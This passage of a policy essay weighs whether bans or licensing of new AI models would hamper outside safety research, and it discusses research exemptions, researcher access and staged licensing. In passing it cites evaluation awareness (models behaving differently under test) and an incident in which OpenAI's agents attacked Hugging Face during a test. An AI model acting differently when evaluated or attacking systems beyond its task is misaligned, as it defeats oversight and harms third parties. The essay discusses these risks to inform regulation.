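Dean Ball considers building and studying new models essential for learning whether they are safe, and a ban on release would still let developers do both. But outside researchers mostly depend on released models. In most of the Anthropic study, Claude trained small published models from companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and outsiders could repeat those experiments. Only the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8 needed access to a model inside the company.

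A ban on new models would therefore not have stopped most of this research. If a ban lasted several years, however, outsiders would be studying old models while developers worked on much more capable ones. A method that works on the old models might fail on the new ones, partly because of evaluation awareness.

The usual reply is to exempt research. The last version of California's SB 1047 would have let developers keep training and evaluating a model that they could not release, and China's filing rules exempt universities and companies that do not offer a service to the public. Such exemptions permit research but don't oblige developers to give outsiders access to their models. A licensing law could require a developer that keeps an unlicensed model to give approved outside researchers secure access to it.

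The law would also have to define research narrowly, for example by capping the number of users and forbidding developers to charge for access. Otherwise, a developer could call a product with a million users a research preview. Research within those limits could still be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a research exemption would normally cover testing, so the exemption should apply only to developers that can isolate and monitor the model.

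Regulators could also learn from real use by first licensing a model for a small group of customers, much as Ruckelshaus started with California. He could accept some failures there because a car with a dead converter still drove normally and only polluted more. A misaligned model could do harm well beyond its first customers, so this approach suits models whose worst failures the developer can contain.
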